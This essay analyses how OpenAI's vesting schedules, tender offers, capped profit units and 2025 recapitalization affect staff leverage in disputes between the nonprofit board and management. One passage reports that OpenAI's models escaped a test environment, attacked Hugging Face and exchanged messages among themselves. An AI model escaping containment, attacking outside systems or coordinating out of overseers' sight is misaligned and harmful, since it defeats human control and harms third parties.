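# How vesting, share sales and equity conversion affect the bargaining power of OpenAI's employees

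## The board, the staff and the cost of leaving

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. It pays its staff largely in equity in the for-profit business, which has become very valuable. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) covered a November 2026 funding round at that valuation. A nonprofit board controls the company, and managers run it. The terms of the equity determine what employees give up by resigning, which affects how hard they can press the board or the managers and which of the two they are likely to side with in a dispute. The best-known dispute came in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 750 employees signed a letter saying they would quit unless the directors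 resigned and reinstated him, as Fortune (2023) reported.

OpenAI keeps most of its equity contracts private. Outsiders know the terms from a few official documents, some court testimony, and many press reports based on unnamed sources.

### Who controls what

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, which employs the staff and issues the shares, through its Class N stock. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for its shareholders. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds that stock, and can also remove them. According to Delaware News (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, obtained the same commitment before agreeing not to oppose the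 recapitalization of October 2025. In that recapitalization, staff and investors exchanged older claims on OpenAI's profits for ordinary shares.

Control of OpenAI is therefore far from proportional to ownership. When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group and Microsoft about 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and investors held the other 47%, which OpenAI gives as a combined figure.

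The division between board and management is blurrier than this suggests. Altman heads management and is also a director of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, so a dispute between board and management would set some directors against a colleague. The two boards also consist almost entirely of the same people. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021 and whose later appointment the Foundation announced. He attends OpenAI Group's board as a non-voting observer. Below, "the board" means the Foundation's directors acting as a body, and "management" means the executives of OpenAI Group.

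### Vesting, liquidity and the exit threat

Employers seldom hand over equity all at once. Suppose a company grants a new employee 400 shares that vest at 100 a year. If the employee resigns after two years, they keep the 200 vested shares and normally forfeit the rest. Many employers add a vesting cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests, which usually lasts twelve months in the industry. OpenAI shortened its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it would eliminate it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed people.

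OpenAI's employees own their vested shares but cannot freely sell them. A person with $1 million in shares of a listed company can sell them in minutes, while a person with $1 million in OpenAI shares has to wait for a sale that the company permits, and may be able to sell only some of them. Staff sell mostly through tender offers, which are organised sales at a set price. In one of these, in 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, which draws on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the amount that staff of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had cashed out at $14 billion. A stock-market listing would change how easily staff can sell. OpenAI took a step towards one with a confidential filing in June 2026, but the date remains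 open, Fortune (2026) reported.

An exit threat is a threat by staff to quit together unless someone changes a decision. If a restaurant owner sacks the head chef and one of the ten cooks resigns over it, the owner has a vacancy to fill, but if all ten say they will leave, the owner has to consider closing the restaurant.

### The cost of leaving

What an employee gives up by quitting has three parts, and a new employer may pay for some of it:

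cost of leaving = *U* + *R* + *S* − *N*

*U* is the unvested equity that the employee forfeits. *R* is the vested equity that leaving puts at risk, *S* is the value of any right to sell that only current staff have, and *N* is what the new employer pays to make up for the loss.

At most companies *R* is close to zero, since vested shares belong to whoever earned them. However, a source told HR Grapevine (2025) that OpenAI staff had in the past feared losing vested equity if they broke a promise not to disparage the company. Even a small chance of losing a large holding matters. OpenAI's earlier share sales raised *S* by making it harder for former employees to take part and penalising those who had joined competitors. In June 2024 the company told staff that current and former employees would take part equally from then on, according to Fortune (2024). If that policy holds, *S* is now small,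 but someone deciding whether to resign has to guess whether the policy will last through the next few sales.

In an invented example, an engineer is two years into a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years. Resigning would forfeit the unvested half, so *U* is $2 million. The engineer sees a 10% chance of losing the vested half in a dispute with the company, so *R* is $200,000. If the engineer stayed, half of the vested shares could be sold in the next tender offer. A leaver might have to wait for a later one, and the engineer would accept 10% less to get the cash now, so *S* is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000. A rival offers $1.5 million in its own equity over the next two years. The cost of leaving, in millions of dollars, is then 2.0 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 1.5, or 0.8.

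The engineer would have to work two more years to earn the unvested $2 million, so the fair comparison is with what the rival would pay over those two years. For a four-year offer, that means only the first two years of pay. The comparison should also include salaries if they differ.

A rising share price raises the cost of leaving faster than it raises the value of the holding. If the shares double while the rival's offer stays the same, the sum becomes 4.0 + 0.4 + 0.2 − 1.5, or $3.1 million, nearly four times the earlier figure. OpenAI's valuation has risen by a similar amount. The recapitalization valued the Foundation's 26% at about $130 billion, which implies roughly $500 billion for the whole company, and a year later the reported figure was two and a half times that. The price of one share will have risen by less, since new investors receive new shares. A competitor that wants to hire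 someone with an old grant has to match the grant's current value.

### One person quitting and everyone quitting

The example has so far assumed that the engineer leaves alone, which does not affect the share price. If most of the staff left, the company might no longer be able to do what its investors paid for, and the leavers' vested shares would lose value too. No one knows how much, though a company with data centres, finished models and long contracts might hold up better than a young research group. For the invented engineer, assume that the price halves.

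| $ million, invented figures | Engineer quits alone | Everyone quits together | Engineer quits after everyone else has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity forfeited | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Fall in value of vested shares | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Vested equity put at risk | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sale rights lost | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| New employer's payment | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Cost of leaving | 0.8 | 1.65 | −0.35 |

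The middle column compares everyone leaving with nobody leaving. By that measure, a mass exit costs the engineer about twice as much as leaving alone. In the last column, the others have already left. The share price has halved and staying will not restore it. The engineer's unvested shares are worth only half as much, so there is less to stay for, and the engineer now does better by leaving. A mass exit can therefore be ruinous for the staff as a group and still be hard to stop once it has begun, like a run on a bank.

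The rival's offer, *N*, may change when hundreds of people leave instead of one. It could fall if they all look for work at once, or rise sharply if one rich company wants the whole team. To leave the engineer no worse off in a mass exit, a new employer would have to pay $3.15 million instead of $1.5 million, or about $2.2 billion for 700 such people. A buyer could cover much of this by buying the vested shares at the old price, which would cancel the fall in value, the risk of losing the shares and the lost sale. The engineer's cost of leaving would then be $0.5 million, less than for quitting alone. So whether staff can credibly threaten to leave together depends heavily on whether someone outside the company is ready to pay.

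### Ability and reason

To have bargaining power over a board, staff need both the ability to leave and a reason to threaten it. A low cost of leaving gives them only the ability. An engineer who agrees with the directors has no demand to make, even with a generous offer elsewhere. The directors may not believe a threat to quit from an engineer who is furious with them but would lose $3 million by leaving.

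Equity can also give employees a reason to threaten to leave. Suppose the hypothetical engineer expects a board decision to cut the share price by a quarter, taking $1 million off the value of the engineer's vested and unvested shares. Suppose also that the directors would give way to an exit threat nine times in ten, and that in the tenth case everybody leaves, at a cost of $1.65 million each. The threat then has an expected cost of $165,000, against a loss of $1 million from keeping quiet, so it makes financial sense. But one more signature among hundreds barely changes the odds, so a person who thinks only of money might let colleagues do the signing. Loyalty, anger, belief in the company's purpose and the wish not to stand apart from one's team probably do much to explain who signs.

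Staff could also threaten to leave if management or investors force the directors out. Their equity gives them a reason to back whichever side looks better for the share price. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, calls people with large claims on an AI company's future profits "superstakeholders" and treats them as a source of pressure towards profit even where ordinary shareholders have little say. On questions of safety and security, however, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard the financial interests of stockholders, as the memorandum with the California Attorney General records. Those stockholders include staff who hold shares, so a board that does its duty may have to make decisions that cost staff money.

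OpenAI anticipated this conflict in 2019, when it announced that every investor and employee signs an agreement that the company's Charter, its published statement of principles, comes first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The open letter by Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign against the loss of nonprofit control, quotes this passage. Such an agreement may weaken an employee's complaint that the board sacrificed the share price, but it doesn't stop the employee from resigning.

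### What backing a board can mean

Staff can support the directors against management in several ways, and the cost of leaving affects each one differently.

The least demanding option for employees is to stay at work. Those who stay give up no equity, and they keep the company running while the directors look for new managers. Their motives are hard to judge, though, because someone who stays out of conviction looks the same as someone waiting for the next shares to vest.

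No equity depends directly on whether an employee signs a petition against the board. But when nearly everyone else has signed, as in 2023, the few who have not are easy to identify, and they may soon be working under the managers they declined to support.

In ordinary times, employees may matter most to the directors as a source of information. The safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, but its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. Kolter has testified that the committee formally asked for a model's delay twice and asked for more information on many other occasions. Employees often know of trouble first. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed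 the models exchanging messages in May, but outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. The memorandum with California entitles the Foundation to call on OpenAI Group's employees where it reasonably needs them for its mission, but it creates no channel for employees to reach a director without management's knowledge.

Speaking publicly carries more risk, and *R* is again part of the sum, because a critic with vested shares has to consider what the company might do about them. Former OpenAI employees were among those who signed the April 2025 open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in control. People who have already left have no unvested equity to lose, though any shares they kept could still be at risk.

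Employees can also vote if their shares carry a vote, but shareholders cannot appoint directors of OpenAI Group. They can remove directors by a two-thirds majority, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). At the ownership shares of October 2025, all employees and investors together would have 47% of the vote, so they would need Microsoft or the Foundation to join them. If the Foundation voted to keep a director, about nine in ten of all the other shares would have to be voted for removal. An employee who wants to protect a director can vote against removal, but the Foundation alone already holds most of the votes needed to block it. Shareholders of OpenAI Group have no power to remove members of the Foundation's board.

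## Profit participation units: a capped claim on profits

Until October 2025, OpenAI's staff held profit participation units (PPUs) instead of shares, so they had no shareholder vote. The Information described the units in 2023 as "essentially, rights to future OpenAI profits". OpenAI said it capped what staff could receive. In late 2023 some commentators argued that the cap gave long-serving employees a reason to sell as soon as they could and to stop caring what happened to the company. Whether that argument holds depends on how the units worked and whether the cap ever limited what anyone received.

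### What a holder owned

According to a letter from OpenAI (2024) to a departing employee, an employee worked for OpenAI OpCo, LLC but held units in Aestas Management Company, LLC, under a "Unit Grant Agreement". Aestas Management Company had an interest in Aestas, LLC, a holding company that was above the capped-profit business, OpenAI Global, LLC, in the ownership structure.

The public part of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) is the best evidence of what unit holders could do. A notice on its first page warns that the company "may never make a profit" and may put all its cash into research without owing its members anything. Holders therefore received no money from a unit until OpenAI chose to pay out profits or somebody bought the unit. Staff had no control over payouts. When OpenAI (2019) announced the capped-profit structure,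 it said only directors without a financial stake could vote on payments to investors and employees.

The other common forms of equity are all shares or ways to get one. An ordinary share is part-ownership of a company, usually with a vote. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so someone with an option at $10 gains $20 when the share reaches $30, and nothing if it stays below $10. An RSU is a promise of the share itself, so its holder would receive the full $30 without paying for it. A PPU also cost its holder nothing, but it carried only a claim on profits. Raines, in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, points out that Uber listed on the stock market without ever having made a profit, while a PPU in a company that never made one would be worthless to anyone who had not sold it in time. In 2025 OpenAI gave holders an alternative to selling or waiting for profits when it exchanged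 the units for ordinary shares.

Press reports often blur these differences. Fortune's account of a December 2024 sale calls the units RSUs, although OpenAI moved to RSUs only in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). Regulatory filings are more precise. *Supplement No. 10* (2025), from Destiny Tech100, an investment fund with a small indirect holding in OpenAI, lists profit participation units and common stock as separate types of security.

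Units gave staff no say over who ran OpenAI, because the nonprofit controlled the business through a manager, OpenAI GP, LLC. The Aestas agreement expressly denies a vote to "assignees", who include former employees whom the company has treated as withdrawn. They could not see the company's books either. Once a year they could pay an outside accounting firm to check whether they had received the payouts they were owed, but the firm could answer only yes or no.

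### Who could sell, and when

Under the Aestas agreement, any transfer of units needed the company's consent, and a transfer that broke the agreement was void. Vested units could be sold in tender offers, for which the manager set the price, date and number of units and chose who could buy and sell. The manager was formally a company under the nonprofit's control, but Altman signed the agreement as its chief executive. Staff with unsold units had good reason to ask which side in a dispute was more likely to deliver the next sale.

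OpenAI reportedly also made staff wait two years after a grant before selling. Fortune's source said sellers in the December 2024 sale had to have received their grants more than two years earlier, and The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports the same wait for the October 2025 sale. The public part of the Aestas agreement requires only that units be fully vested and leaves other conditions to the manager, so OpenAI could probably have shortened the wait at any time.

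According to the wealth adviser Aspiriant's guide *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), PPU holders typically paid capital gains tax when they sold. People with RSUs may instead owe income tax when a sale or listing occurs, and often have to sell some shares to pay it. If that is right, PPU holders could keep their units for years without a tax bill, so tax gave them little reason to sell quickly.

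### How a cap changes what a holder wants

In 2019 OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. It said that employees' returns were also capped, but gave no figure, and that it negotiated caps in advance with each partner. The cap usually reported for staff is ten times the grant's original value. That figure does not come from a published contract, and National Law Review uses it without citing a document. Under such a cap, an employee with a $2 million grant could never receive more than $20 million.

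If *G* is the value of the grant, *V*₀ the company's valuation on the day of the grant and *V* its valuation now, then a tenfold cap makes the holding worth

the smaller of *G* × *V* / *V*₀ and 10 × *G*.

The formula ignores any new units issued since the grant, so it overstates the gains.

The table applies the formula to four $2 million grants from different dates. In late 2023 OpenAI was arranging a share sale at a valuation of $86 billion. The research firm Sacra estimated in *OpenAI governance by force* that early investors, who invested at a valuation of $1 billion, were up 86 times at that price. It estimated that investors from 2021 were up 4.3 times, which implies they bought at a valuation of $20 billion. The $27 billion figure comes from Victor's *OpenAI's New Weapon in Talent War With Google*, which reported that OpenAI's recruiters were urging Google researchers to join before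 the price rose.

| Valuation at grant | Worth at $86 billion | Worth at $172 billion | Valuation at which the holder reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (2019) | $20 million | $20 million | $10 billion |
| $20 billion (2021) | $8.6 million | $17.2 million | $200 billion |
| $27 billion (2023) | $6.4 million | $12.7 million | $270 billion |
| $86 billion (after the sale) | $2 million | $4 million | $860 billion |

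The 2019 grant would be worth $172 million at the $86 billion valuation if it had no cap. Because of the cap, its holder gains nothing if the company doubles in value, and loses nothing unless the valuation falls below $10 billion. The recruit who joined at $27 billion gains more than $6 million from the same doubling.

The cap also changes how much risk a holder should want the company to take. An employee whose $2 million grant dates from a valuation of $8.6 billion is exactly at the cap, with units worth $20 million. If management proposed a plan with an even chance of doubling or halving the company's value, this employee would end up with either $20 million or $10 million. The average is $15 million, so the employee is better off if the plan does not go ahead. The 2021 employee would end up with $17.2 million or $4.3 million, an average of $10.75 million. That is more than the $8.6 million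 the units are worth today, so on money alone this employee should support the plan. A board that wanted to slow the company down might have found allies among people at their cap, as long as slowing down did not threaten the value they already had.

### The argument that capped staff think short-term

Commentators in late 2023 reasoned that, at a valuation of $86 billion, many employees had already reached their tenfold cap. Because these employees could never receive more, the commentators argued, they had a strong incentive to cash out and no financial reason to care about the company's long-term value.

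The first half of this is right for anyone who had actually reached the cap. An employee who can have the full $20 million today should take it, because waiting cannot increase the amount and may reduce it.

Few employees can have been near a tenfold cap, however. At a valuation of $86 billion, only grants made when OpenAI was worth less than $8.6 billion could have grown tenfold, and by 2021 the company was worth more than twice that. OpenAI had around 100 employees in March 2019, about 400 when The Information reported on the earlier 2023 sale, and roughly 750 by the November letter, so nearly half the staff had joined within the year. Those near the cap probably included some of the most senior employees.

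The waiting period further weakens the argument. If the two-year rule already applied in 2023, most of the staff could not have sold anything that autumn, whatever their cap. Those who could sell stood to make a great deal while still far below their cap. Sacra estimated that an engineer with two years at the company had about $8 million of PPUs available for the sale, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Someone expecting $8 million within weeks may well think about the short term, but the pending sale explains that better than the cap does.

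Even an employee at the cap needed the company to do well for as long as they kept their units. Suppose there is an even chance that OpenAI will pay out enough profit for the employee to receive the full $20 million, and otherwise it pays nothing. The units are then worth at most $10 million today, and anything that improves the odds makes them worth more. The holder still benefits if OpenAI survives and makes money, but gains nothing from growth beyond what is needed to pay the full $20 million. Long-serving staff could also receive new units, since the Aestas agreement allows for further grants. If each grant had its own cap, someone at the limit on a 2019 grant could still have had much to gain from a 2023 grant.

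### Whether the cap limited anyone

Raines cites an estimate that OpenAI could lose as much as $5 billion in 2024. While the company was losing money, nobody could reach the cap through profit payouts. So if the cap reduced what staff received in those years, it did so by lowering the price of the units they sold.

PPUs seem to have sold at the same price regardless of when they were issued. Raines, citing the pay-data site Levels.fyi, writes that all PPUs had the same value, and Fortune's source gave a single price of $210 for the December 2024 sale. Under the Aestas agreement, a unit's economic terms pass to the buyer unless the company agrees otherwise. If a cap was one of those terms, a 2019 unit that had already reached it should have sold for less than a 2023 unit, because it had little or no room left to grow. Perhaps OpenAI gave buyers a new cap, or perhaps the cap applied only to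 profits and not to sale proceeds. In either case, an early employee could sell for more than ten times the original value.

The Decoder's report on the October 2025 sale supports this. It says that shares held by people who had bought in seven years earlier had risen more than a hundredfold, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold limit on sale proceeds. However, the report does not make clear whether these early holders were employees or how much any of them sold.

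The largest known holding is less useful as evidence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). OpenAI had already removed the cap by then, so the figure does not show what the old terms would have paid. For it to be ten times the stake's original value, the stake would have to have started at about $3 billion, three times what early investors thought the whole company was worth. Brockman also said that he had never put his own money into OpenAI, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. An investor's cap is a multiple of the price paid, but for someone who paid nothing it has to be a multiple of a value that OpenAI assigned, and OpenAI has not published how it set that value.

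OpenAI changed its investors' caps more than once. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, quotes Altman describing the cap as "single digits now" in 2021, apparently for new investors. It also cites 2023 press reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, of a cap that would rise by 20% a year from 2025. By 2025 some investors had different terms again. Republic's *OpenAI*, an offering page from an investment platform, describes interests whose payouts could not exceed the original investment plus a 25% annual return until they converted into shares. At that rate an investor would need more than ten years to reach ten times the original investment. Nobody has shown that any of these terms applied to staff, but employees who watched OpenAI revise its investors' caps could reasonably have expected it to revise theirs, and those who expected a higher cap still had a reason to want the company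 to grow.

A strict tenfold cap would have affected more people as the valuation rose. At the late 2024 valuation of $157 billion, it would not yet have limited grants made at the 2021 valuation of $20 billion. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, it could have limited every grant made at a valuation below $50 billion, including those of the recruits who joined in 2023 at a valuation of $27 billion. OpenAI removed the cap in that month's recapitalization.

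OpenAI has not published in full the documents that would show how much the cap mattered. National Law Review noted in May 2026 that the size of grants, the caps and the lock-up terms were still not public. The public part of the Aestas agreement omits the section on distributions and uses the term "Eligible Units" without including its definition. The individual Unit Grant Agreements might show whether OpenAI set a different cap for each year, whether the cap covered sales as well as profits, and whether a buyer got a new cap.

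## Unvested equity: what is forfeited on leaving

Staff could keep and sell only the units that had vested, whatever OpenAI's profit cap allowed. The RSUs OpenAI has granted since January 2026 also have to vest. For someone who joined recently, unvested equity (*U*) is probably the largest part of the cost of leaving.

OpenAI has not published its vesting schedules. According to OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024, staff of that subsidiary receive "Restricted Membership Units" under a group-wide plan, and these units carry both service and performance conditions. An employee meets a service condition by staying for a set time. A performance condition depends on an event or result, which at private companies is often a sale or stock-market listing. Some awards may therefore have required more than time served to vest.

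### How a four-year grant vests

American start-ups usually spread a grant over four years with a one-year cliff. The first 25% vests when the employee completes a year (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*), and the rest commonly vests monthly or quarterly.

Suppose the invented engineer's $4 million grant has a one-year cliff and then vests monthly. After two years the company adds a top-up grant worth $2 million, which vests monthly over the next four years. The table shows how much the engineer would forfeit by quitting at each date. In the last column, the share price doubles during the second year, before the top-up, and then stays level.

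| Time since joining | First grant, unvested ($ million) | Top-up, unvested ($ million) | Lost by quitting ($ million) | Lost if the share price has doubled ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 4.0 | none yet | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Just before one year | 4.0 | none yet | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| One year | 3.0 | none yet | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Two years, before the top-up | 2.0 | none yet | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Two years, after the top-up | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
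| Three years | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Four years | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Five years | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Six years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top-up gives the engineer as much to lose after two years as on the first day, whereas without it the engineer could quit after four years and forfeit nothing. A company that wants to keep people has to go on making new grants, because the unvested part of each one shrinks as it vests. If the engineer received $1 million every year, with each grant vesting over four years, the unvested balance would eventually move between $1.5 million just before a new grant and $2.5 million just after it, so the engineer would always forfeit something by leaving.

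The rise in the share price adds $2 million to what the engineer would forfeit by leaving after two years. It adds nothing by year four, because all the shares granted early at the lower price have vested by then.

Top-ups may also affect which side an employee takes in a dispute. In ordinary times, management presumably decides who gets the next one, so an employee who sides with the directors could keep their job and every existing grant but still do badly in the next round.

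### How much equity staff receive

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) gives a consistent total of $6 billion for the year, but it also relies on the Journal, so the two figures do not confirm each other. According to The Decoder, the calculation uses projections for 2025, and the average is about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before going public.

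Company accounts in Britain give firmer numbers for a small group. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that the UK arm had an average of 110 staff that year and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each. Shares made up £168 million of that, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a summary of a Guardian article. That is about £1.5 million per person. The total cost per person had almost doubled in a year.

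A few very large awards can pull such averages well above what a typical employee gets. Part of the increase may also come from the revaluation of old grants. The Irish accounts treat the group's awards as liabilities, and accountants normally revalue such liabilities as the share price moves.

These figures allow only a rough guess at how much staff would forfeit by leaving. If the average employee received $1.5 million of equity every year, and each grant vested over four years, the unvested balance would vary between $2.25 million and $3.75 million. OpenAI has been hiring too fast for its staff to fit that pattern closely, so the true average could be some way outside the range.

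### The bonuses of August 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited several of OpenAI's researchers. The day before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, Altman announced a "special one-time award" for about a third of the staff, citing "movement in the market", according to *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent* (Gülen, 2025).

Telecomlive's *‘Scared’ of Mark Zuckerberg offers, OpenAI gives special one-time bonus*, which draws on The Verge, reports that about 1,000 researchers and engineers, including some who worked on safety, would receive bonuses. The most sought-after researchers would get several million dollars each, and engineers would get hundreds of thousands on average. OpenAI would pay in quarterly instalments over two years, and recipients could choose between stock and cash.

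The purpose of the bonuses suggests that recipients have to be employed on each payment date. If so, the instalments work like a short vesting schedule. A researcher with a $4 million bonus would receive $500,000 a quarter and give up $2.5 million by quitting after three payments. The last payments would fall in 2027, so the incentive to stay is already weakening.

The choice between stock and cash matters in a dispute with the board. Both make quitting more expensive, which gives employees more reason to stay at OpenAI. Stock also gives them more reason to oppose a board decision that would reduce the company's valuation, because its value changes with the share price and a cash bonus's doesn't.

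### The end of the vesting cliff

OpenAI ended its six-month cliff in December 2025 so that new employees would be bolder at work and not worry about being dismissed before any of their equity had vested, according to the Journal, which Nusca cites. Competition for recruits probably mattered too. Elon Musk's xAI had shortened its vesting period that summer, and HR Grapevine quotes Zaheer Mohiuddin, co-founder of Levels.fyi, as saying that companies are dropping the cliff because they need to be more competitive. Walker, who works at Carta, which manages equity records for start-ups, reasons that OpenAI would rather see someone leave after six months with a large sum than fail to hire them.

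The hypothetical engineer's grant vests at about $83,000 a month. With a twelve-month cliff, an engineer who quits after eleven months forfeits the whole $4 million, including about $917,000 for work already done. Without a cliff, the engineer keeps the $917,000 and forfeits about $3.1 million. The engineer also has less reason to stay for the twelfth month, since doing so now secures $83,000 in shares instead of the $1 million it secured under the old rule.

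With a six-month cliff, the most the engineer could lose for past work was just under $500,000, so the April cut from twelve months to six had already removed about half of the penalty. The cliff makes no difference from the first anniversary onwards, so ending it did nothing for long-serving staff. But OpenAI has many newcomers. The bonus reports imply a workforce of about 3,000 in August 2025, while the Journal's figures for the year put it at roughly 4,000.

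A cliff also gives managers more power over new employees, because they can dismiss someone in the fifth month and leave that person with no equity. New employees had to weigh that risk before taking a safety concern to a director. Dismissal still normally stops further vesting, but new employees now have some vested equity almost from the start.

### Whether unvested equity keeps people

Companies that fear losing staff may grant more unvested equity, which makes its effect on turnover hard to measure. A researcher who simply compared companies could find high turnover alongside large grants and wrongly conclude that the grants don't reduce turnover.

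*The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) avoids this problem by using an American accounting rule, FAS 123-R. The rule required companies to count stock options as an expense, including old options that had not yet vested. Companies could avoid the charge on old options by letting them vest at once, and 723 did so. This shortened the average chief executive's wait for vesting by 19 months and let one who left keep an extra $0.8 million, about a year's worth of equity pay.

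Each company's deadline depended on when its financial year ended, a date it had usually set long before. Companies whose year ended between June and December had to act in 2005, while those whose year ended between January and May had until 2006. Voluntary departures rose at the companies with the 2005 deadline and, a year later, at those with the 2006 deadline. A general improvement in the job market would not have produced that pattern.

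Increasing the share of options that vested early by one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differed) raised chief executives' yearly rate of voluntary departure from 5% to 21.2%. Among a wider group of top executives, turnover rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. An earlier version of the study, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015), estimated a smaller rise for top executives, from 8% to 16%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. It also found that several top executives were more likely to leave together at successful firms, which is the closest this research comes to evidence on a collective exit.

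The evidence suggests that unvested options delay ordinary employees' departures. In *The Option to Quit*, Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) studied American listed companies that gave options to a broad range of staff. In the three years after a large grant, yearly turnover fell by about two percentage points. If a typical firm loses 20% of its staff a year and gives options to half its workforce, that means about a fifth fewer departures among people with options. Turnover fell only when the stock market had risen since the grant. This suggests that the options caused the fall, because unvested options are worth little after a poor market. In the fourth year, when most of the options had probably vested, turnover rose again, reversing 87% of the earlier reduction.

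*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) followed individual employees and found that option holders' rate of quitting rose by between 88% and 239% shortly after vesting. The options had delayed departures by three to five months on average. The sample came from Chinese firms listed in the United States, according to *Employee Stock Options* (Chen, 2025), a review for a Swedish government agency.

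A delay of a few months may not help much if a company wants to keep its researchers for a decade. It could matter a great deal in a dispute with the board, since the one in November 2023 was over within a week. However, all three studies count only people who left, not those who threatened to.

### From listed companies to AI researchers

The direction of these results probably holds at OpenAI, but the percentages should not be applied there. Jochem and colleagues caution that their estimates apply only to firms whose decisions depended on the accounting deadline. Chief executives also differ from researchers in their thirties because some executives leave to retire or take time off.

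The form of the equity differs too. Options stop retaining employees once a fall in the share price makes them worthless, whereas RSUs should retain people through a moderate fall. Employees of listed companies can normally sell vested equity at once, but OpenAI's staff have to wait for a tender offer, so their departures may cluster after share sales more than after vesting dates. The study by Aldatmaz and colleagues found that turnover rose when most of an employee's equity had vested, a point that employees who receive regular top-ups don't reach.

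Other evidence suggests that equity matters more for retention at companies like OpenAI. *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) found that companies cut their option grants when American states adopted a legal doctrine that made it harder for employees to move to rivals, and increased them again where states later rejected the doctrine. The cuts occurred especially at companies that did a lot of research and had rivals nearby. OpenAI does a great deal of research, has competitors in the same city and operates in a state that does not enforce most non-compete agreements. The study shows that employers believe equity keeps people, but it doesn't show that they are right.

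Chen describes a further reason, from earlier work by the economist Paul Oyer. When an industry booms, employees get better outside offers, but their unvested equity usually becomes more valuable too. Both have happened at OpenAI. The equity continues to discourage employees from leaving only if its value rises as fast as those offers.

### When a rival pays for the forfeited equity

In 2025 some offers rose much faster. If a rival replaces everything an employee would forfeit, *N* is as large as *U*, and unvested equity doesn't affect the decision to leave. This is the main objection to treating vesting as a constraint on staff, and Meta's recruiting is the best evidence for it.

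Altman said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He was losing people to Meta at the time and had reason to make its offers sound excessive. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts the largest packages at $300 million over four years and says some included far more readily saleable pay than other companies offered. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, were among those who moved. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counts ten scientists and engineers whom Meta hired from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, but says Meta offered none of them $300 million. Angel One's *OpenAI Becomes the Highest-Paying Tech Startup* puts the eventual number of hires at more than 20.

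Those reports do not say how much each person forfeited or received in return. But a package worth $30 million, a tenth of the highest reported figure, would be five times the most that the hypothetical engineer could forfeit. The objection is correct for people with offers of that size.

These twenty people were less than 1% of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees, and Meta had picked them individually. A rival could protect every employee from this loss only if it were willing to hire them all. If the average unvested balance is $3 million, replacing it for 4,000 people would cost $12 billion, before any extra pay to attract them. Microsoft did offer to match the pay of the whole staff in 2023, but OpenAI then had fewer than a fifth as many employees and was worth far less.

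A replacement grant usually has to vest as well. Meta's new recruits received a signing bonus, a salary and stock, but the stock could take more than four years to vest, and someone who left early could forfeit part of it. A recruit therefore gives up unvested OpenAI equity on the day of leaving but receives much of the replacement over several years, and risks losing the job before it all vests.

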